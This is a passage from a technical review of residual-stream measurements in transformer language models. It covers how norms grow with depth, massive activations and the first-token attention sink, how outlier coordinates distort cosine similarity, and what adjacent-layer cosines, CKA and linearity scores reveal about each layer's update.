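Growth is exponential if the norm rises by the same factor at every layer, linear if it rises by the same amount, and stepped if most of the rise happens at a few layers. Adding each layer's output to the residual stream can produce any of these patterns. According to Figliolia and Millidge, growth with depth can be roughly linear early in training, when the layers' outputs still point in nearly the same direction as the embedding.

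In newer models, the norm clearly grows with depth, but the shape of the growth curve is less certain. Csordás and colleagues plotted norms layer by layer for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and saw rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, where the updates grow more slowly than the residual stream. With such updates, the norm can keep growing exponentially only if the updates also increasingly align with the stream.

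*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives both a total and a per-layer factor for three models. If growth were uniform, the two would imply a number of layers:

| Model | Total growth over the layers analysed | Growth factor per layer | Layers needed at that rate | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 | 1.111 | 13.9 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 | 1.077 | 5.5 | 26 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 4.4 | 1.326 | 5.3 | 36 |

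Growth at 33% per layer through all of Qwen3 8B would multiply the norm by more than 10,000, so that rate can only describe a small part of the model or a few exceptional layers. The total growth for GPT-2 small is also well below the eightfold increase in the standard deviation mentioned earlier. The measured rate evidently depends heavily on which layers are included and how the average is taken, so a single growth rate is hard to interpret without those details.

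*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the growth as exponential across models. In its example, Llama 3.2 1B, the mean norm rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so the numbering makes sense only if it counts sublayers. More importantly, many curves fit a start and an end value, so these two values don't show that the growth is exponential. The paper also derives exponential growth from the additive update, but such growth requires the updates to grow with the stream, and addition alone doesn't make them do so.

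In some models, the norm appears to jump sharply between layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) lists what seem to be the largest jumps: a factor of 309.7 at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.0 at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B, but only 1.5 at layer 1 of OLMo 2 7B. The Llama jump probably comes from a few token positions with very large norms. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) found an average norm of only 12 in the closely related Llama 3 8B, with a maximum of 549. Including even one such position per text in an average can make a steady curve for ordinary tokens look like a sudden jump.

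Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and otherwise identical settings, and found that the variance after the last layer increases with the number of layers. This shows that deeper models end with a larger norm, but not how the norm grows within a single model. Muhtar and colleagues describe the growth as slower than exponential, although the theoretical result they use assumes exponential growth.

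Exponential growth describes the norm well over long stretches of layers in GPT-2 XL and several models of its generation, but the evidence does not support it as a general law for current models.

### Does growth drown the early layers?

Suppose the stream has a norm of 100 and an early MLP adds an output of norm 5. If the stream's norm grows 4.5% per layer, it reaches about 375 thirty layers later, so the MLP output's norm is then 1.3% of the stream's instead of 5%. This smaller share does not by itself show that later layers hardly use the output.

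An experiment on GPT-2 XL tests this by removing older outputs, including the embedding, from the stream, so that each sublayer receives only the sum of the most recent outputs, up to a horizon k. The "effective layer horizon" is the smallest k at which the model still works essentially as before.

At the shortest horizons the model's loss (its average prediction error) is almost 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model and 10.8 for guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A model with a very short horizon therefore predicts little better than chance. The loss falls smoothly towards 3.14 as the horizon grows, most steeply between about 10 and 25. GPT-2 small seems to have too few layers to show such a horizon.

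The norm curve helps explain the gradual fall. Cutting everything older than k layers removes exactly the earlier state h_(l−k) from h_l. At 4.5% growth per layer, the removed vector is 64% as long as the current stream when k is 10, and 33% when k is 25. The experiment's description counts k in sublayers at one point and in layers elsewhere. If k counts sublayers, the removed vectors are longer, at about 80% and 58%. Growth at this rate makes old content smaller relative to the stream but leaves a lot of it in place.

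The loss curve probably exaggerates how quickly old outputs lose their importance. Layers near the bottom have no outputs older than the horizon k, so a longer horizon leaves more of the model untouched. With a horizon of 25 layers, about half of GPT-2 XL runs normally. Part of the improvement in loss at longer horizons therefore comes from disturbing fewer layers. Applying horizons of up to 20 only from layer 20 onwards would make every horizon disturb the same layers, but it would not test the layers below.

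Cutting the stream also creates a bias in the other direction, because it removes anything that all tokens have in common, and normalisation then enlarges what is left. Later layers receive inputs unlike any in training, which can raise the loss even if those layers never used the specific information in the old outputs. Replacing the old part with its average over many tokens, instead of deleting it, would reduce this problem.

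GPT-2 XL gets much worse without outputs that are 10 layers old, so the results do not support the strong claim that norm growth makes early outputs too small to matter. The good performance at long horizons is harder to interpret, since later layers can read an old feature and write it again at a larger size. The original output would then be unnecessary even though the model still uses its content.

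In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers in between, and measured how much the later layer's update changed. The direct effect was strong for some pairs of layers, and the two layers were not always close together. An output can therefore remain useful to a particular later layer long after it has become a small part of the stream. As the neuron example in the previous section showed, a small component can matter a great deal if it lies in a direction that some neuron responds to.

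### What the next layer receives

Only ratios of norms within one model, such as growth factors, can carry information about its computation, because the overall scale of a norm curve is arbitrary. In a pre-norm model, doubling every entry of the embedding table and doubling every sublayer's output, by scaling its last matrix and bias, doubles the norm of the stream at every layer. The normalised inputs stay the same, and so do the predictions.

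Gupta and colleagues recorded the stream for one million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven models, before and after the normalisation that feeds the attention sublayer. Four of them illustrate how much of the difference in length disappears. The figures are averages over layers:

| Model | Norm before (mean ± standard deviation) | Largest norm before | Norm after (mean ± standard deviation) |
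|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 236.9 ± 37.0 | 7,186 | 21.4 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 811.8 ± 40.3 | 5,962 | 6.7 ± 0.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3 ± 19.6 | 3,288 | 26.2 ± 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.1 ± 3.2 | 549 | 29.5 ± 0.6 |

The norm of GPT-Neo's residual stream is 67 times that of Llama 3's, but its attention sublayers receive vectors with smaller norms. Within Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation falls from 26% of the mean to 2%. After normalisation, the vector norms differ from √d only because of the learned gains.

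Different tokens' inputs therefore differ almost entirely in direction. If norms cluster as tightly across prompts as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports, a model's norm curve will look much the same for a poem as for a physics problem, even though the layers compute different things. The curve shows how much each layer lengthens the vector, but not which features the layer adds, moves or removes.

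The norm matters more during training. Doubling the stream's length halves the effect of a small change of fixed size after normalisation, so the gradient that passes back through the sublayer is also halved. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls the stream's magnitude "close to free in the forward direction and consequential in the backward one". A steep norm curve can therefore indicate how strongly gradients pass back through different layers, even where it reveals little about what those layers compute.

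## Means, outlier coordinates and the first token

A few exceptional coordinates or tokens can determine the shape of an averaged norm curve, and they can distort means and cosines as well.

### The coordinate mean

The coordinate mean μ of a state and the variance σ² of its coordinates together give the norm:

‖h‖² = d(μ² + σ²)

This holds because the variance equals the average squared coordinate minus the squared mean. The vector (2, −1, 0, 1) from the earlier example has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25, so its squared norm is 4 × (0.5² + 1.25) = 6.

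The component of h along the all-ones vector, (1, 1, …, 1), is the sum of the coordinates divided by that vector's length of √d, which gives √d · μ. If θ is the angle between the state and the all-ones vector, then

μ = ‖h‖ cos θ / √d

and cos² θ is the share of the squared norm that comes from the mean.

Gupta and colleagues measured this angle in the seven models whose norms they recorded. Before normalisation, the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees in six of the models, including both Llama models, which use RMSNorm and so never subtract the mean. In GPT-2 XL it was 101.5 degrees. The averages and spreads they report imply that the mean accounts for about 4% of the squared norm in GPT-2 XL, about 0.1% in the other LayerNorm models and less than 0.01% in the Llama models.

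They conclude that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is redundant once a model is trained, since there is almost nothing to subtract. This is less clear for GPT-2 XL. For the other models, they note that the result is roughly what chance would produce, because random directions in such high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular.

A mean near zero reveals little about how active a layer is, because positive and negative coordinates cancel. The root-mean-square size of a coordinate is about 18 in GPT-Neo 1.3B and 0.19 in Llama 3 8B, yet the mean is tiny by comparison in both models. Even a vector with a single non-zero coordinate is almost perpendicular to the all-ones vector, at an angle of 89.1 degrees in 4,096 dimensions. The angle that Gupta and colleagues measured would therefore barely reveal whether a state had nearly all its length in one coordinate.

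When the mean is near zero, a plot of the standard deviation just repeats the norm curve. A mean of exactly zero at every layer may only be the result of analysis software rewriting the weights, as in the GPT-2 measurements of the previous section.

### A component that all tokens share

The mean vector causes a different problem. Each token's state at a layer can be written as m + a, where m is the layer's mean vector and a is the token's deviation from it. If two tokens have deviations of equal length, at right angles to each other and to m, the cosine between their states is

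‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖a‖²)

If the shared offset m is three times as long as the two tokens' deviations from it, their cosine similarity is 0.9, even though they have nothing else in common. If m is ten times as long, the similarity is 0.99.

The formula also applies to a single token before and after a layer. Suppose the layer leaves m unchanged but replaces the token's deviation with a perpendicular one of the same length. If m is three times as long as the deviation, the adjacent-layer cosine is 0.9, even though the layer has replaced everything that distinguishes this token from the others. Centring, which subtracts each layer's mean vector from that layer's states, reduces the cosine to 0.

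Centring can also raise the layer-to-layer cosine. If a layer adds the same long vector to every token, the uncentred states change direction, but their deviations from the mean stay the same, so the centred cosine is 1. Centring therefore hides the part of a layer's update that is the same for all tokens.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that most coordinates of the mean vector start small, grow in magnitude through the layers and tend to keep their sign. This suggests a shared offset that grows without changing direction much, which would raise the cosine similarity between adjacent layers. But the offset cannot be the only source of similarity. They also correlated each coordinate's values at neighbouring states across 1,000 text samples. Computing a correlation subtracts the coordinate's average at each state, so a constant offset cannot raise it. The typical correlation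 was still above 0.8 in the earliest layers. Differences between texts therefore also persist from one state to the next, at least at the last token position, where they took their measurements.

Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted a single mean, computed over all samples and all 64 states, before running a principal component analysis (a method that finds the directions in which data vary most). Their plotted trajectories therefore still include the movement of the mean vector through the layers. Subtracting a separate mean at each state would have removed this movement.

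The model doesn't centre its states in this way. If m is three times as long as a token's deviation, the deviation makes up only 32% of the length of the normalised vector that the next sublayer receives, compared with all of it if m were zero. A long offset therefore affects the computation even if it doesn't help distinguish one token from another.

### Massive activations

In some models, most of the residual vector's length at a few token positions comes from extreme values in a handful of coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers add the extreme values to the stream. The values persist because the sublayers that follow change these coordinates by amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end, one or more sublayers cancel them by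 adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

| Model | Number of sublayers | Sublayer that adds the values | Sublayers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

All five of these are MLPs, since each layer has two sublayers and the MLP comes second. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear at the second of 32 layers and disappear at the second-to-last. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two.

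The MLPs of these models compute two lists of numbers from the input and multiply them entry by entry, so for certain inputs the output grows with the square of the input's component along one direction. Sun and colleagues found that the few coordinates with extreme values all respond strongly to nearly the same direction, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions. Extreme values also arise without this type of MLP. A model they trained with the older two-matrix MLP reached a largest activation of 3,369, compared with 3,818 for the otherwise identical baseline.

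The first token produces massive activations almost regardless of what it is. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards the direction that triggers them. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations, and in Qwen3 8B 151,830 of 151,936 did. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations at later positions, because in early layers they attend mainly to themselves.

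Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same abrupt start at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The norm and direction of the first token's state then stayed nearly constant through the middle layers and hardly differed between inputs. Qwen3-4B's input has no special start-of-text token, so a fixed embedding can't explain this.

The effect on an averaged norm curve depends on the length of the text. In this made-up example, ordinary tokens grow steadily from a norm of 10 to 44, and the first token has a norm of 1,000 while it carries the extreme values:

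| Point in the model | Ordinary token | First token | Average, 10-token text | Average, 1,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the values enter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Just after | 11 | 1,000 | 110 | 12 |
| Halfway | 20 | 1,000 | 118 | 21 |
| Just before cancellation | 40 | 1,000 | 136 | 41 |
| After cancellation | 44 | 60 | 46 | 44 |

With 10 tokens, the average norm jumps elevenfold at one layer, plateaus and then drops by two thirds, even though the norms of nine of the tokens grow steadily. This curve might mislead a reader into thinking that the model works in three stages. With 1,000 tokens, the average rises smoothly.

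The height of the plateau is also a poor guide to how well a model works. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, and its predictions got slightly worse. When they trained on twice as much text, the largest activation fell to 1,848, and its predictions improved.

Gemma 7B has the opposite pattern. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that all its tokens start with large norms, probably because of the embedding layer. The first token's norm stays large, while the other tokens' norms shrink and then grow again in the late layers. A curve averaged over tokens would therefore fall and then rise, even though the first token stands out in the middle layers as it does in other models.

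### How one coordinate can dominate the cosine

Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, one with the value 1,000 and the other 4,095 with values near 1 in size. A layer leaves the large coordinate alone and replaces the rest with a new set of the same total length, at right angles to the old set. The cosine between the two states is

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 4,095) = 0.996

Without the large coordinate, the cosine similarity would be 0. The relative update size is similarly misleading, at 0.09 with the large coordinate and 1.41 without it.

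Smaller outliers also raise the cosine substantially. A coordinate 64 (√4,096) times the typical size contributes as much squared length as all the others combined, which gives a cosine of 0.5 in this example. At 200 times the typical size, the cosine is 0.91.

If only the first token has such a coordinate, the average cosine over a long text hardly changes, because no single token's cosine can exceed 1, whereas a norm has no upper limit. The average cosine becomes unreliable if many tokens share an outlier coordinate. Joining all the states of a text into one long vector before computing the cosine also makes the result unreliable, because each token then counts in proportion to its squared length. If the first of 200 tokens has a norm of 1,000 and the others have norms of 20, the first token accounts for 93% of the total squared length.

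The warning about outlier coordinates in transformers comes from Timkey and van Schijndel's *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). They studied 12-layer, 768-coordinate versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. At each layer they drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and computed the cosine between the two vectors, x and y. Coordinate i contributes x_i · y_i / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) to this cosine, so they could calculate each coordinate's share of the average. They then removed the largest contributors and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain.

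| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |

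In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

The two halves of the table describe separate problems. A large coordinate with a constant value pushes every cosine towards 1, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs look more similar. If the large coordinate varies from token to token, it also affects which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel found both problems in the later layers. In the embedding layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, removing the top five coordinates changed almost nothing.

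Cosine similarity also depended on token position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. For tokens at other positions, the average was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

These cosines compare different tokens at the same layer, so the percentages don't apply to adjacent-layer cosines, which compare a token with its own earlier state. But by the same arithmetic, a coordinate that supplies most of a state's squared length before and after a layer will also supply most of the adjacent-layer cosine.

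It is odd that the extreme values lie in single coordinates, because nothing in the architecture except normalisation distinguishes one set of axes from another, as the first section explained. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested several explanations on a 200-million-parameter model. The outliers still appeared when LayerNorm had no mean subtraction or separate gains for each coordinate. When they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the outliers vanished from the stream's own coordinates, and the model performed just as well. They suspect that the outliers come from the Adam optimiser, which scales the training step separately for each parameter, but they don't consider the question settled. A rotation would spread a long component over many coordinates without reducing its effect on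 norms or cosines.

### The first token and the compression of middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that a first token with a long vector also distorts a measure of how varied a text's vectors are. They stack the vectors of all the text's tokens into a matrix and compute how the vectors' total squared length is divided among perpendicular directions. If a few directions account for most of it, the entropy of the division is low, and researchers call the representations compressed. Entropy is low in the middle layers of many models.

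Let c be the squared norm of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens' vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single direction accounts for at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared norm of all the vectors, and for more if the other vectors partly align with the first. If the first token has norm 1,000 and 199 others each have norm 20, c is about 12.6 and the share is at least 92.6%.

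In six models run on 7,500 mathematics problems, the entropy fell at the layers where the first token's norm jumped. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. An experiment on Llama 3 8B tested whether the jump causes the fall by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. That token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the extreme values build up at several layers, and the entropy recovered fully only with interventions at all of them.

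They take the result as evidence that middle layers compress information, and note that simple classifiers trained on a model's states work best at 25% to 75% of its depth. The theorem does not support this interpretation, because low entropy by itself shows only that one vector is much longer than the rest. The bound holds even if the other 199 vectors are all perpendicular to one another, which would be no compression at all. The first token's long vector may still affect the other tokens indirectly, because many attention heads put most of their weight on that token whatever the text contains. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In the experiment on Llama 3 8B, removing the extreme values also removed the sinks.

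The first token also differs from the others in how much its state changes over many layers. *OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) compared each token's normalised state at one layer with its normalised state at every other layer. In Mistral 7B, the first token becomes a sink at layer 2, and the cosine between any two of its later states is close to 1. In Llama 2 13B, its states form groups of layers, with cosines near 1 within a group and about 0.8 between groups. The token at position 50 has similar states at neighbouring layers, but the differences accumulate, and its final state has a low cosine with its state just after the sink appears.

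The cosine between adjacent layers is high both for a token whose state stays nearly constant and for one whose state drifts steadily, so it barely distinguishes them. The cosine between layers ten or twenty apart distinguishes them clearly. If a plot includes the first token in short texts, that token's nearly constant state makes the middle layers appear to do less than they actually do to the tokens that carry the content.

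### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to leave position 0 out of the average. In the ten-token example above, this turns the jump, plateau and fall into a smooth rise. The token still has to stay in the text, because if it is removed, the new first token will almost certainly develop massive activations itself. The average also still includes any massive activations at later full stops and line breaks. Reading only the last token, as Fernando and Guitchounts do, avoids position 0 as well, but a passage often ends with a full stop, and the result describes only one position per text.

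Exceptional tokens have little effect on the median, whatever their position, as long as they are a minority. In the example, the median norm just after the values enter is 11, the norm of an ordinary token. But the median also hides any minority, including tokens to which a layer makes large, useful changes. A layer that leaves 60% of tokens unchanged and rotates the rest by 90 degrees has a median cosine of 1. Plotting a few percentiles alongside the median would reveal the rotated tokens.

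Researchers can also rescale every token's vector to the same length before pooling the vectors, for instance to compute a mean vector or the entropy of a text. Each token then counts equally, so a first token with a long vector can't outweigh the other 199. Rescaling discards the norm, and it doesn't change an outlier coordinate's share of a vector's squared length. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the coordinate that was 1,000 still accounts for 99.6%.

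Centring, which subtracts the mean vector, removes the effect of a large coordinate if its value is constant, but not if it varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by comparing the cosines between words with human judgements of word similarity on four standard sets of word pairs. Centring helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates had exceptionally high variance.

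Centring can make unrelated tokens look similar if the average includes the first token. Suppose that the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and that the first of 20 tokens has the value 1,000 in one of them, while the other tokens have values around 1 in size everywhere. The mean is then about 50 in that coordinate, so subtracting it gives every ordinary token a value of about −50 there. That value makes up about 38% of the token's squared length, and pairs of unrelated tokens end up with cosines of about 0.4. Excluding tokens with such extreme values before computing the mean avoids this problem.

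Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation over many tokens, so that all coordinates count about equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found it the most successful correction. It improved agreement with human judgements in all but the early layers of BERT, and it brought the last layers, which had done much worse than the middle ones, to about the same level. Removing the seven directions of greatest variance was generally effective, but the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with human judgements. Replacing values with their ranks helped everywhere, though often less than standardising did.

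Standardising has some drawbacks for comparisons between layers. It enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, and these may contain little except noise. It also works only because the extreme values happen to lie along single coordinates. In a rotated copy of the model, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would not isolate the large component. If each layer has its own means and standard deviations, the difference between two standardised states is no longer a rescaled version of the update. Using the same means and standard deviations for both states avoids this, but a change in the mean vector then counts as movement again.

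All these corrections also change what the statistic measures, because the model uses its outliers. According to Sun and colleagues, the near-constant vectors at tokens with massive activations work like extra parameters, which attention heads use to form sinks. Shi and colleagues weakened the outliers' influence in Qwen3-4B, without retraining, by masking some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 53.8 to 54.3. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are useful and that weakening them is better than removing them.

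Other evidence suggests that models can do without extreme values. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers of their models and found that, in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had very little influence on the predictions. But they zeroed each coordinate after normalisation, so its size still contributed to the norm used to divide the other coordinates. Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation after each sublayer, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved its predictions. This doesn't show that a model that has already learned to rely on extreme values can do without them.

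The outliers are hard to disregard because they affect how normalisation scales every other coordinate. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the value of 1,000 raises the root mean square of the state from about 1 to 15.7, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 6% of the size they would have without it. The cosine of 0.996 therefore accurately measures how little the normalised vector changes, although the cosine of 0 without the outlier is also accurate for the other 4,095 coordinates. The next sublayer can still use those coordinates if its weights for them are large enough.

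## How similar successive layers are, and what each layer adds

In trained language models, a token's vector usually points in almost the same direction after a layer as before it, and the first and last few layers tend to change it most. A small change in direction can mean that the layer's update is small, or only that the update is small relative to a residual stream vector with a very large norm. Researchers have therefore also measured the updates directly and skipped layers to see what depends on them.

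### Measured cosines

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, measured the adjacent-layer cosine in seven sizes of Meta's OPT on C4 web text. The median was above 0.95 in every model. In the largest, OPT-175B, it was around 0.99 from the second layer onwards, and the first layer changed the stream's direction most. They also found that the stream's norm was far larger than the norm of what each sublayer adds to it, which is enough to explain the high cosines.

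A cosine of 0.99 between successive layers means the vector turns by about 8 degrees. The total change over many layers depends on the directions of these turns. If every layer turned the vector in the same direction within one plane, it would be about perpendicular to its starting direction after 11 layers. If every layer instead turned it in a new direction, perpendicular to all earlier states, the cosines would multiply, and its cosine with the starting direction would be 0.90 after 10 layers and 0.38 after 95. Liu and colleagues found that similarity falls as the gap between layers widens, but stays high for layers a few steps apart.

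They measured the similarity in order to make text generation faster. For any one token, only a small part of a layer produces sizeable output. They could switch off about 80% of the attention heads and 95% of the MLP neurons and still get nearly the same predictions, but the parts they had to keep differed from input to input. Their system therefore uses small networks to predict which parts of the next layer to run. Because the stream changes slowly, these networks can make the prediction from an earlier state, while the current layer is still running. With this system, OPT-175B generated text about twice as fast as with the best existing software, with no loss of accuracy. The method uses the high cosine only to infer that the next layer's input is roughly predictable. It doesn't assume that the layer does little, and it still runs every layer.

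Csordás and colleagues also found very high cosine similarities, often close to 1, between the residual stream at adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They attribute this to the tendency of a transformer's vectors to share a common direction. They consider the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream more informative.

### Centring and half-layer steps

The similarity doesn't disappear when researchers remove the offset that all tokens share. To remove it, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, subtracted each layer's mean vector from the states of Pythia models. They then averaged the cosine between adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. The states were still fairly similar from layer to layer, and more so in larger models. They say they subtracted the mean because the norm grows with depth, but growth in length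 can't affect a cosine.

The trend with model size may partly be due to the number of layers. If every layer added an equally long vector at right angles to the stream, the cosine halfway through a 12-layer model would be 0.926, and halfway through a 24-layer model 0.961. Pythia 160M has 12 layers and Pythia 410M has 24, so we would expect some increase even if their layers behaved identically. Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers, so the number of layers could not explain a difference between them.

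Lawson and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what the states contain, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They used one dictionary for all layers and allowed 32 directions per state. If a token's state barely changed between layers, the same directions should stay active. Most directions were active at several layers over the whole sample, but often at only one layer for a single prompt. For a single token, the variance in the layers at which a direction was active was only 1% to 10% of the variance across all tokens.

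So the features the dictionary detects can change from layer to layer even though the vectors stay similar. The limit of 32 exaggerates this somewhat, because a direction that drops from 32nd to 33rd place disappears from the description.

Fernando and Guitchounts found that similarity across single sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B rose with depth, and that attention changed the vector less than the MLP did. These values aren't directly comparable with cosines for whole layers. If attention and the MLP each turn the vector by 10 degrees, the whole layer can turn it by anything from 0 degrees, if the second turn reverses the first, to 20 degrees, if the second continues the first.

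They also found that the updates got longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. Later sublayers therefore add longer updates but turn the vector less, which is possible because the stream also grows. Adding a perpendicular update of length 3 to a stream of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.958, while adding one of length 6 to a stream of length 40 gives 0.989.

Fernando and Guitchounts also measured mutual information, which is how much a coordinate's value at one state reveals about its value at the next, whether the relationship is linear or not. It fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose, which seems to contradict the rising similarity. If the values were normally distributed, mutual information would rise with correlation, since a correlation of 0.8 implies 0.51 nats and a correlation of 0.95 implies 1.16. They suggest that the model moves from complex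 non-linear relationships to simpler linear ones, but the fall may instead result from how they calculated mutual information. Their published formula adds up probability densities without multiplying them by the size of the intervals, so the total shrinks when values spread over a wider range, and the coordinates grow with depth.

| Study | Model | Text | Step | Centred? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
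| Liu and colleagues | OPT, seven sizes | C4 web text | One layer | No | Median above 0.95 |
| Lawson and colleagues | Pythia | 10 million tokens | One layer | Yes | Higher in larger models |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B | Last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages | One sublayer | No | Rises with depth |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Ten mathematics problems | One layer | No | Often close to 1 |

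### Agreement with a measure that ignores rotation

The cosine compares a token with itself. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how two layers arrange a whole set of examples. For each layer, a researcher centres the states and computes the dot product of every pair of examples, which gives a table K with one row and one column per example. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

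CKA = trace(K K′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Rotating all the states together leaves their dot products unchanged, so it doesn't change CKA. If a layer used a single rotation to turn every state by 90 degrees, CKA would be 1 and every token's cosine would be 0.

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, compared average cosine similarity with CKA in DeiT-S, a 12-layer image-classification transformer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, and measured how similar each layer was to the last layer. The average cosine followed the same trend as CKA. They conclude that the layers hardly rotate the representation as a whole, and they attribute this to the residual connections.

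The agreement between cosine similarity and CKA depends on centring, which Jiang and colleagues applied before computing their cosines. Without it, a large offset shared by all examples could keep the cosine high even when a layer had completely rearranged the examples relative to one another, which would make CKA low. Their main test also compares layers with the last layer in image models, so it only indirectly supports using adjacent-layer cosines in language models.

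The pattern of similarity also depended on the training data. In the ImageNet model, similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers, until states far apart were almost perpendicular. In the CIFAR-10 model, the later layers had similar states, which Jiang and colleagues read as a sign that those layers are redundant. But when they applied the final classifier to each layer of a 12-layer model trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, accuracy on the training images kept rising up to the last layer, so the later layers made the states easier to classify even though they changed them only a little.

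### A nearly linear step

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) tested how well a linear map can predict one layer's states from the previous layer's. In several families of language models, the relationship was almost perfectly linear, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. The fit got worse when they removed the residual part and predicted only what the layer adds.

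Most of the high score can come from the update being small compared with the stream. If the update is 10% as long as the stream, a linear map that just copies the old state has a squared error of only 1% of the stream's squared length, even if the update is impossible to predict. A linear map can therefore fit the whole state almost perfectly even when the update is strongly non-linear. To learn whether a layer's own computation is linear, researchers have to examine the update separately.

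### Size and direction of the updates in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues examined the updates separately, using their ten mathematics problems from the GSM8K set. In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the relative update size was fairly steady. It fell sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and stayed low until it rose again in the last few layers.

The cosine similarity between the update and the stream changed at the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then negative through most of the rest of the first half. It switched abruptly to positive around the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret these signs as the model first gathering context from neighbouring tokens, then refining features, then erasing, and finally strengthening what is already there.

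The two limits that they state for the cosine also apply to this description: features can overlap, and the cosine can miss new content. The missed content can be most of what a layer adds. Suppose a layer adds a new perpendicular component 30% as long as the stream and strengthens the existing direction by 5%. The cosine between update and stream is 0.16, which counts as strengthening, but the new component accounts for 97% of the update's squared length.

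In this example, made-up values for the size and direction of the updates follow the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, and the other two columns follow from them:

| | Relative update size | Cosine between update and stream | Growth factor | Adjacent-layer cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer in the first half | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.025 | 0.878 |
| Layer in the second half | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.058 | 0.983 |

The norm grows more at the later layer, although that layer's update is less than half as long, relative to the stream, as the earlier one. The adjacent-layer cosine also rises, but it doesn't show that the update's direction relative to the stream has reversed. Even when the cosine between the update and the stream is negative, the norm grows as long as that cosine is above minus half the relative update size. A layer can therefore erase in this sense while the stream gets longer.

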